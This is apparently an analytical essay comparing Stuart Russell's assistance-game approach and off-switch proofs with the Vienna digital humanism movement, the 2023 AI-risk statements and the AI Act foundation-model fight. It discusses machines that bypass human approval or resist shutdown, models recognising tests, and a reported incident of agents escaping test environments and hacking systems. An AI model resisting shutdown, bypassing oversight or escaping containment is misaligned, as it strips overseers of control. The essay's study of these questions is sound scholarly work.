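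The result changes when the human makes mistakes. Suppose the machine is now 90% sure that the action is good, and the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the machine defers, the human permits a good action with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Deferring is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8, so the machine no longer defers.

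| What the machine does | 60% sure the action is good | 90% sure the action is good |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | −2 | 7 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a human who never errs | 6 | 9 |
| Defers to a human who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 6.8 |

With these payoffs, the less certain machine would keep deferring until the human erred about 43% of the time. The more confident one would stop at about 18%, and a machine that was 99% sure would stop at 2%. Requiring the confident machine to consult the human before deciding would not help. If the human said no, the machine's confidence that the action was good would fall from 90% to about 69%. The action would still be worth about 0.8 on average, so the machine would go ahead.

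### How much the proof proves

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged human error and wrote that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. This is sensible, but a machine far more capable than people might have similar grounds for denying every adult an off switch.

Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence justifies lowers the value the machine produces, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assumed that the machine can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision about the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

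Neth, a philosopher, shows how small a chance of error can remove an assistant's reason to ask before acting. In his example, an assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. If Alice's answer is always reliable, Rob should ask her first. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, because Rob mishears it or she is deceiving herself, Rob does better by booking without asking.

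Neth accepts that Rob is being reasonable, since it is probably right about the hotel, as long as its initial beliefs, which statisticians call its prior, are reasonable too. But the design was meant to spare engineers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. This seems to be the most serious technical objection, and it matters most for irreversible actions, where a single failure to ask may do permanent harm.

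The machine may also know things that the human does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, give the example of an assistant that helps someone delete files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely:

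| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human cannot tell which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since the worst result of running the older code is −1. The best assistant therefore bypasses the human half the time in this example, even though she is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can sometimes make the assistant defer less.

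In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) studied groups of machines that would each wait for approval if the others were switched off. The machines still wait as a group if the value of their joint action is the sum of the separate values, but some may prefer to act without approval if their actions interact in other ways. This is a practical concern now that companies run AI agents in large teams.

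Agrawal and colleagues also worked out exactly when a single machine stops deferring to the human, in the common case where its beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve. If μ is the value it expects, σ measures its uncertainty and β measures how erratic the human is, the machine defers only while μ is between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). With σ = 10 and β = 5, for example, it stops deferring once μ exceeds 10, and doubling β to 10 lowers that limit to 5.

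Other approaches to the off switch also have difficulties. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when doing so sets back their other goals. So the objections to Russell's design don't justify returning to fixed objectives, but they do mean that "provably beneficial", his term for the machines he wants, overstates what the proofs show. Neth describes the general dilemma that strong assumptions allow interesting proofs, but about machines that may never exist, while little follows from assumptions weak enough to cover real machines.

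### Preferences or rights

A more basic reason for digital humanists to hesitate is that they start from rights and dignity, while Russell starts from preferences. Suppose a million people would each slightly enjoy reading a celebrity's medical file. A machine that adds up preferences would publish the file if their combined enjoyment outweighed the celebrity's distress. A right to privacy is supposed to prevent this, however many people want to read the file.

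Russell could reply that people also have preferences about rights. Most people would rather live in a society that keeps medical files private, and a machine that had learned this would rarely publish one. This reply works well for rights that people value strongly, but less well for people who have learned to expect little. Someone who grew up under constant surveillance may show no strong preference for privacy, but they have the same right to it as anyone else. Russell himself warns that culture and propaganda mould people's preferences to suit those in power.

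The two starting points also lead to different views of consent. A machine built on Russell's principles would help a user sell her data if she really wanted to, whereas Prem thinks she has no right to sell her privacy.

Russell and the digital humanists also differ on human control. In an assistance game, Russell's design, human control is valuable because the human has information that the machine needs. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant with all of the human's information never has to defer. Under the manifesto, a decision that affects human rights belongs to people even if a machine would make it better. A digital humanist could therefore accept Russell's design for today's machines, which lack some of that information, but reject it for the very capable machines that worry him most.

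Some technical work, such as *The Specification Trap* (2025), points towards a compromise. The paper raises an objection that Nida-Rümelin could share, since he thinks no formula can weigh our reasons against each other. It follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values have no common measure. If Berlin was right, the single scale of value that an assistance game is meant to discover does not exist, so being unsure what is on it does not help.

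Mathematicians can model preferences without a single scale. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for a human who cannot compare some of her options, perhaps because she is applying several standards. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that AI safety requires such incomplete preferences, along with "non-Archimedean" utilities, under which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Rights work in roughly this way. An engineer could rank respect for rights first and let the machine serve preferences only where rights leave it a choice. Somebody would then have to specify the rights, which is a smaller version of Russell's original problem. But a list of prohibitions is shorter than a list of everything people want, and courts have long experience of interpreting such lists.

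### Reading preferences from behaviour

*The Specification Trap* also argues that assistance games derive an "ought" from an "is", because they turn facts about what people do into instructions for machines. This seems unfair to Russell. He openly states as his first principle that machines ought to serve human preferences, and he uses behaviour only as evidence of what those preferences are.

What people do is often poor evidence of what they want, though. In Russell's example, a chess player makes a losing move, and a machine that assumes she is rational concludes that she wanted to lose. To avoid such errors, the machine needs a realistic model of how people think, including their limited ability to calculate and their habit of breaking a large goal into smaller ones, but nobody has a complete model of this kind.

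Preferences also change, and Russell asks whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has in 2022 or those she will have in 2035. Changing her preferences might even be easier for the machine than satisfying them. Russell sees this danger in social media, and his three principles don't clearly rule it out. A machine could therefore satisfy people's values and still violate the other half of the manifesto's demand, that technology should not shape humans.

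Russell also leaves open whose preferences should count. A machine's actions usually affect many people, some of whom are malicious and some of whom mainly want to be richer than their neighbours. He lists these as open problems that engineers share with economists and moral philosophers. A digital humanist would add that democracies already have procedures for settling such conflicts. Votes and laws are behaviour in Russell's broad sense, so a machine could take them into account. But if the machine infers on its own what the public wants, citizens cannot debate the result or vote against it, and the company that chose the machine's prior has influenced it.

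### Assistance games and today's language models

Developers do not build today's language models in this way. They train a model to predict text, then typically use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture of these models, obviously corresponds to the decision rules that the off-switch proofs assume. In 2022 Russell expected the field to return within a decade to modular systems based on logic and probability, which would have suited his proofs better, but so far language models have become more dominant.

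In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, made the most serious attempt to bring assistance games up to modern scale. They argue that human feedback rewards a model for looking helpful, which can encourage deception, and gives it little reason to ask what the user means. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on what the user actually wants.

They tested this in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier experiments had fewer than twenty. A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero learns separately to predict the plan and the human's next move, then uses these predictions to search for a good action.

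Working with a simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated an expert built about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

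This is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful assistants, but it is not evidence about control, because the assistant had no off switch to protect and the most harm it could do was misplace a block. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare it with a system fully trained on human feedback, a method they considered hard to apply in Minecraft. They did raise one concern about control when they tried rewarding an assistant only for its own contributions. They warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

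They also sketch how to train a language model in this way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would have to find out the task, and another model would judge the result. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and little reason to fool the user. But the training would depend on how well the simulated user and the judge represented real people.

Two papers from July 2026 deal with the mathematics. In one of them, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a class of games in which the human chooses an action that reveals her goal and the robot recognises it as a hint, which removes its uncertainty about the goal in one step. They demonstrate this with a simple block-building task. They note that computing the best strategy is intractable in general.

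In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, studied a human and an assistant who play many rounds while the human's preferences change. They found the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. With these methods, the pair's average payoff over time approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

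The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, and an assistant may do much better in practice. But the assistant in this model sees the payoff after each round, whereas a real one would have to guess how satisfied its user was. The result is real progress on a problem that had been open for about ten years, and it also limits what "provably beneficial" can mean for machines with finite computing power.

### What digital humanists did with the idea

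Even a perfect design would leave two problems that Russell called "completely unsolved" in Vienna. One is misuse. A criminal could remove the safeguards, and Russell is not optimistic, given the world's record with malicious software. The other is overuse. People might let machines run everything until they could no longer do it themselves, as in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909). This worry is close to Nida-Rümelin's concern for human authorship, and it gave digital humanists an obvious way to continue Russell's work.

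There is little sign that the digital humanists took up Russell's idea of assistance games. The Digital Humanism Initiative's list of its lectures, books and statements runs to early 2026, and no title or description in it mentions them, though a book on the list could still discuss them in passing. The closest later event is probably a March 2025 colloquium where Matthias Scheutz argued that autonomous robots need ethical guardrails with guarantees. TU Wien's centre for AI and machine learning (CAIML) also co-hosted a public discussion of Russell's *Human Compatible*, so his warning at least reached a wider audience in Vienna.

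Some digital humanists may have passed over Russell's proposal because it relies on preferences rather than rights, but a simpler explanation is that few of them design AI systems. Prem noted in 2024 that the movement offered few technical alternatives, although Russell's chapter had presented one three years earlier in a book Prem co-edited.

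## The Vienna statements of 2023 and the charge that extinction fears distract

In the spring after ChatGPT's release, digital humanists and AI safety campaigners both took their concerns to the public. The Digital Humanism Initiative (2023) published a statement on ChatGPT in March. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* called for the world to give "the risk of extinction from AI" the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

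The Digital Humanism Initiative (2023) responded with a new statement on 5 July, after a summit in Vienna. The initiative warned in the first sentence that concern about generative AI as an existential threat "should not distract us from the immediate dangers at hand".

### The four texts compared

| | Initiative, March | Pause letter, March | Extinction statement, May | Initiative, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
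| Threat | Scams, fake news, malware, deepfakes, pupils who stop learning to think, and the political power of a few companies | Propaganda, lost jobs, machines that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation | Human extinction | Fake news and simulated people in elections, distrust of all institutions, and the loss of a shared reality |
| Who is to blame | Large technology companies | Laboratories in an "out-of-control race" | Nobody | Companies that profit from anger, and anyone who uses AI to subvert democratic debate |
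| Remedy | Regulation, independent research, public information and democratic control of AI | A pause or a government moratorium, then audits, regulators, liability, watermarks and safety research | A "global priority", with no measures | Legal liability for companies and individuals, and citizens' assemblies |
| Signatories | No individuals | 27,565 by 5 May 2023 | Leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | No individuals |

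The two March texts have more in common than one would expect from the July statement. The Future of Life Institute asked about propaganda and jobs before it asked about machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and wanted to keep such decisions away from "unelected tech leaders". The Initiative wrote that AI "cannot be left in the hands of a few powerful companies". Both objected to the race between those companies, and the Initiative added that they were running a huge experiment on their users without their consent.

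The Future of Life Institute and the Initiative disagreed about what was wrong with the race. The institute thought the danger was its speed. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, blamed competitive pressure more than the people under it, and a pause that bound everyone would have relieved that pressure. The Initiative objected to the power of the companies, which a six-month pause would not have reduced. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the pause also did not cover systems already on the market, so criminals could have kept using GPT-4 to write scam emails.

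The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its May statement to one sentence. It explained that experts found it difficult to speak about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement would show how many of them took these risks seriously. The brevity also made the statement easy to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, and it required nothing of them. None of the three is among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, whose proposal would have stopped their work for six months.

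The Initiative held its summit on 3 and 4 July with the Institute for Human Sciences (IWM), the Digital Enlightenment Forum in Brussels and a network at Bard College named after the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. IWM's *Digital Humanism Summit 2023* (2023) puts the number of experts at more than 50. The final statement reads in places like Arendt's work on totalitarianism. It warns that people unable to tell fact from fiction would lose their "common world" and, isolated and afraid, look for ideologies that made sense of the chaos.

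The July statement does not deny that AI could become an existential threat, and it asks governments to deal with "the full range of AI challenges". But it describes the other side's concern as "super intelligent robots taking over the world". This is unfair to a letter that never mentions robots and devotes much of its space to audits, regulators and liability.

Its remedies are milder than the March demand for democratic control of AI. According to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Digital Humanism Summit on AI and Democracy* (2023), the participants had discussed breaking up technology companies "if necessary", but the statement only asks governments to discuss the concentration of power. Its most concrete legal proposal is to remove or reform shields such as Section 230, a 1996 American law that protects online companies from liability for content that others provide. Reform would put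 pressure on platforms that spread deepfakes, but it would probably have less effect on the companies whose models produce them, since those companies can hardly say that the content came from someone else.

### Digital humanists who signed the safety texts

Moshe Vardi, a co-author of the Vienna Manifesto, signed the pause letter. So did Stuart Russell; Daron Acemoglu, an economist who has lectured in the Initiative's series; and Marc Rotenberg, an American privacy lawyer who spoke at the July summit. Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist from Grenoble, appears in a blog's copy of the early signatures, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), but not among the prominent names that the Future of Life Institute published. His signature on the extinction statement is certain because the Center for AI Safety lists it, along with Russell's. Vardi, Rotenberg and Hannes Werthner,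 who initiated the manifesto, are not among the roughly 200 leading names on a 2024 copy of the Center's list.

Vardi's reasons for signing had little to do with extinction. For *Why They're Worried*, a course study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Vardi told them that he "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. His reason fits digital humanism, since the manifesto he had helped to write four years earlier makes the same point about technology in general.

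He was not unusual. Almost nobody in the study had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. The signatories worried about misinformation, lonely people becoming attached to chatbots, lost jobs, concentrated power and damage to the environment, which are close to the Initiative's own concerns. The sample is small and covers only people who answered, but it shows that signing the pause letter is poor evidence that someone expects extinction.

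A signature under the May statement is better evidence of concern about extinction, because the statement contains nothing else to agree with. About five weeks after the Center for AI Safety published Sifakis's name under it, he spoke in the opening session in Vienna, directly after Vardi, according to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Digital Humanism Summit on AI and Democratic Sustainability*. Vardi had also signed a safety text. The opening slides (IWM, 2023) list the Future of Life Institute's warning as one of six positions in the debate and state that nearly everyone wants public governance of AI. Two days later the Initiative presented existential concern mainly as a possible distraction.

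It is not clear how that happened, though Vardi may have had some influence. He had told Struckman and Kupiec that "Doomsday is not upon us" and that people must deal with "the clear and present danger", and the July statement calls unregulated generative AI "a clear and present danger to democratic sustainability". But Americans often use this legal phrase. No individual signed the statement, so it doesn't commit Vardi, Sifakis or any other participant to its views.

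### Rotenberg's two campaigns

Rotenberg, the president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), worked with both sides at once. The Future of Life Institute released the pause letter on 29 March, a week after the date it bears. The next day, CAIDP filed a complaint against OpenAI with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Fortune (2023) reported that CAIDP wanted the FTC to stop OpenAI from deploying GPT commercially until safeguards kept ChatGPT from deceiving people and perpetuating biases. The complaint refers to the pause letter but was not a reaction to it, because CAIDP had announced its plan ten days earlier.

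The letter and the complaint complemented each other, because the letter was about models that nobody had trained yet and the complaint was about one that OpenAI was already selling. But the letter appealed to the laboratories' goodwill, with a government moratorium as a fallback, whereas CAIDP asked the FTC to apply an existing law against unfair and deceptive trade practices. "What we need is a practical solution," Rotenberg said in The Spokesman-Review, and he expected the FTC to provide it.

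He continued to work with both sides. CAIDP issued a youth letter on AI risks in April 2023 and campaigns for a ban on facial surveillance and for the Council of Europe's AI treaty, according to its *Statement to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2025). In Vienna that July, Rotenberg compared AI laws around the world, and in April 2024 he gave a lecture in the Digital Humanism Initiative's series. One lawyer's week is little evidence about politics in general, but Rotenberg's work on extinction did not keep him from working on deception and bias.

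### The distraction argument

The July statement contains the distraction argument in a single sentence and does not defend it. Critics of the AI safety community have made it at greater length, and it comes to this:

1. Attention, political effort and money for dealing with AI are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of them away from harms that are already occurring.
3. Large AI companies benefit, because the talk makes their products seem powerful, makes their executives seem indispensable as experts, and directs regulators towards future systems instead of the ones on sale.
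4. So people who care about the public should talk less about extinction.

The argument had influential supporters in 2023 and 2024. An editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, points out that existential risk had by then come up in the White House, in Downing Street and in a speech to the European Parliament. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out a catastrophe. The article also includes a complaint from the global South that rich countries can fear for humanity's future while being indifferent to people who are suffering now.

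The first premise is true of a parliamentary committee's time and a foundation's money, since whatever goes to one risk is unavailable for another. It isn't true of worry, because someone who starts to fear a loss of control over AI can still fear for her job.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues make the scholarly case for the second and third premises in *AI and the falling sky* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024). They argue that headlines about extinction give the risk too much weight, and that nobody can estimate its probability from past cases, the way insurers do for ordinary accidents. They also report that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that his view directs resources away from present concerns such as global poverty. The trade-off between spending on AI and spending on malaria nets is real, but it doesn't follow that research on extinction takes money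 from research on biased algorithms.

On the third premise, Jecker and colleagues point to a conflict of interest. They argue that companies that profit from AI should not lead the debate about its ethics, but authors with industry affiliations published 71% more on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022, according to figures they cite from Stanford University's AI Index. The figure does not help their argument, because it covers the AI ethics literature as a whole, much of which is about bias and fairness. If industry money makes a topic suspect, the study of present harms is suspect too. Someone at the Vienna summit evidently saw this, because the Initiative's summary of the first session includes the point that ethics may distract from the issue of power.

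The third premise fits the extinction statement much better than the pause letter. A company that signs one sentence about extinction looks responsible and gives up nothing, so readers may reasonably be suspicious. The pause letter asked the same companies to stop their most important work. In either case, a motive for saying something does not make it false. The conflict of interest is a good reason to discount what Altman says about the danger, whether he calls it large or small, but it is no reason to discount what Sifakis says.

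Even if the first three premises were true, the fourth would not follow without a judgement about how likely and how bad extinction is, because a large enough risk can justify distracting people from other problems. Jecker and colleagues seem to accept this, since instead of silence they propose a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other urgent concerns. The Initiative made no estimate of the risk in July and said only that it was not the "imminent problem".

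### Common causes and common remedies

AI safety campaigners usually reply that nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that the world must confront misuse and misinformation as well as the threat to human existence. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a joint letter calling for three American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

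The two kinds of harm share causes. Companies rush to release models because their competitors do, and their engineers cannot explain why a model gives one answer and not another. This process produces both models that invent court cases and models that evade shutdown. Several remedies would therefore help with both. An independent auditor with access to a model can test it for both racial bias and dangerous capabilities. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent any harm for which a court could make it pay, although it works badly for a catastrophe after which no courts would function.

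The reply goes too far if it implies that all the remedies coincide. Citizens' assemblies and a reform of Section 230 would do almost nothing about a system that resists correction, and research on such systems would not help a teacher whose pupils let ChatGPT write their essays. On some questions the two sides want opposite things. According to The Decoder, Tegmark wants strict control of open-source models, which he compares to blueprints for biological weapons. The Initiative complained in March that universities could no longer keep up with the companies and that nobody could build such tools in a garage. Strict control of open models would make both problems worse, so a government would have to choose between the two sides here even if it had unlimited attention.

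### What the survey experiments found

The best evidence on the second premise comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

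Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

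The headlines about existential risk worked as one would expect on fears of catastrophe. They raised AI's perceived capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about the public, the same headlines should have lowered concern about present harms. The differences from the control group were these:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Third study |
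|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18 increase remains clearly significant after a correction for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies. With that many tests, some differences will look real by chance. The increase is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts, since people who had read about extinction thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harm. Only the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact supports the argument, but it just misses significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

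This is strong evidence against a simple version of the second premise, in which frightening headlines make people worry less about other problems. It is weaker evidence against the version that matters most in politics, in which problems compete for limited attention. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas real coverage goes on for months. A rating scale also lets people rate every worry highly, while a minister with one hour for AI cannot give every problem full attention. Hoes was careful about this when the University of Zurich announced the results, saying that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

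Communication specialists have since raised the opposite worry, that talk of extinction moves too few people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it has not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to picture. Public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, safety campaigners stand to gain more by taking up the digital humanists' subjects than digital humanists stand to lose from talk of extinction. The evidence from signatures is mixed. The pause letter had 31,810 signatures by August 2026, only about 4,000 more than in May 2023, but the 2025 statement on superintelligence had more than 134,000.

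None of this measures how legislators spent their time. The pause letter did not bring about a pause, but Tegmark counts it a success because it made the dangers of AI a mainstream subject. Surveys cannot show whether that came at the expense of other subjects, which would require looking at particular laws.

### The election forecast

The Initiative's statements contain forecasts that readers can check, an advantage over the extinction statement, which gives no date or probability. In July 2023 the Initiative named elections in the United States, South Africa, Taiwan and the European Union, all held in 2024. It expected deepfake speeches and simulated people who would talk to individual voters about their concerns, and it wrote that the public would find it hard to tell what was real.

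Deepfakes did appear, but they had much less effect than the Initiative had expected. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a collection by the magazine *Wired*. Half of the cases involved no intent to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI, by editing a video or hiring an impersonator. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified around that year's major elections. Meta has an obvious interest in reporting a low number, but Kapoor and Narayanan, who have no such interest, reached a similar conclusion.

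The Initiative could reply that it feared distrust more than deception. It predicted "radical doubt", in which people stop believing anything. A voter who knows that deepfakes exist may dismiss a genuine recording, for example, and counting fake videos would not measure that. The reply is fair, but it makes the forecast much harder to test. The Initiative had also called the danger "imminent" and tied it to specific elections.

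So the Initiative was largely wrong about 2024. One election year is weak evidence about later ones, since the tools keep improving. But the cases from 2024 suggest that the Initiative put too much weight on the technology, because an edited video can mislead voters as effectively as a synthetic one. This weakens its forecast more than its legal remedy, since a platform liable for a misleading video would be liable however it was made.

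### What language models could not do

The Initiative's judgement of the technology looks worse now than it did in 2023. In March of that year it described ChatGPT and similar systems as good at imitating conversation but "rather limited at the functional level", with a "lack of reasoning and abstraction capabilities" and very limited models of the situations they talk about. The same month, the Future of Life Institute wrote that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. An informed person could have defended either description at the time, because ChatGPT failed at simple puzzles and made up facts, as the Initiative noted, while GPT-4 did well in many professional exams.

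At the summit in July, the claim widened from one product to machines in general. In its summary, the Initiative wrote that, unlike humans, "machines cannot abstract, have no situational awareness".

Neither version of the claim fits the systems of 2026, which have reached gold-medal standard on Mathematical Olympiad questions and proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Such work takes long chains of reasoning about abstract objects, and a system cannot do it by estimating which word usually comes next in a newspaper article, at least in the sense the Initiative meant when it explained ChatGPT that way.

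The Initiative had made a claim about what the systems could do "at the functional level", and at that level they now reason well, even if, as a digital humanist might answer with Julian Nida-Rümelin, a machine can prove a theorem without understanding it. The denial of situational awareness has also become hard to defend, because models now often recognise when someone is testing them, one of the abilities that worry safety researchers most.

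One warning in the March statement has held up very well. The Initiative feared that models might "even inadvertently, cause dramatic accidents" and leave it completely open who was responsible, a concern it mentioned briefly between the education of children and the cost of cybersecurity. The 2026 incident in which AI agents got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems fits this description closely. It also fits the AI safety community's description of a small loss of control, so it is hard to decide whether to classify it as a present harm or an existential risk.

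This makes the July ranking of dangers hard to keep. The Initiative ranked superintelligence second on the grounds that it was not imminent, a view that is easier to hold if one believes machines cannot abstract. Anyone who still wants to rank it second in late 2026 needs another reason, such as confidence that laws and human oversight will control very capable systems.

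## The fight over foundation models in the AI Act, 2023

Four months after the Vienna summit warned that fear of extinction might distract people, the Digital Humanism Initiative and the Future of Life Institute campaigned for the same rule. Both wanted the AI Act to impose legal duties on companies that build foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. On 10 November 2023 France, Germany and Italy turned against this idea, and for four weeks it was unclear whether the duties, or even the Act, would survive.

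### How the models got into the bill

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on high-risk ones such as recruitment, and left most others alone. A company that built a general model for others to adapt only had to cooperate with the companies that turned it into products. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal study of the negotiations, the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, trained for one task such as classifying images.

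The governments in the Council revised this approach several times. Under Slovenia's presidency they excluded general-purpose AI from the bill, and under France's they added a section on it. Their joint position of 6 December 2022, reached days after ChatGPT's release, extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the details to a later implementing act. A provider could avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

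In April 2023 a group led by researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and other organisations criticised this kind of loophole. One of them was Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of talk about existential risk. According to the Mozilla Foundation's summary of their brief, they argued that developers make the decisive choices about data and design, that companies further down the chain cannot repair the resulting faults, and that a standard legal disclaimer should not free a developer from responsibility. They wanted a broad definition that covered more than chatbots, and warned against putting narrow tests in the law because companies would treat them as boxes to tick. Another 57 institutions and individuals signed the brief.

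Parliament's rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had proposed in March to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Parliament's position of 14 June was milder. Providers of foundation models would have to involve independent experts and reduce foreseeable harm to people's health, safety and rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that their content came from AI and summarise the copyrighted material they had trained on. Parliament also wanted all these companies to follow six principles, which were the Expert Group's 2019 requirements except accountability.

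On 17 October the press reported that the negotiators were considering splitting the models into tiers, with outside audits for the "very capable" ones. *Byte by byte* (2023), a study by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, cites a paper dated 13 October in which Microsoft had already argued for rules on only the most capable models.

### Three governments change course

At the meeting on 10 November, opponents in the Council rejected any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's team left. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the meeting ended two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, who advised a German member of Parliament, told the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) that as he left the room he would have given the Act a 0% to 10% chance of passing. His estimate was back to 50% by the following Wednesday,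 according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in a joint paper on 18 November. They argued that the risk lies in how AI is used, not in the technology. The same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, and in their view only the second use needs strict rules. Providers would publish technical data sheets with the intended uses and the results of bias studies, and follow a code of conduct. The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it.

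The governments wanted to protect two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which hoped to compete with the American laboratories. In June, 150 European companies had already warned in an open letter that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". In another letter on 23 November, DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), 33 industry representatives supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency. They noted that only 8% of European companies used AI and that barely 3% of the world's AI "unicorns", start-ups worth over a billion dollars, came from the EU.

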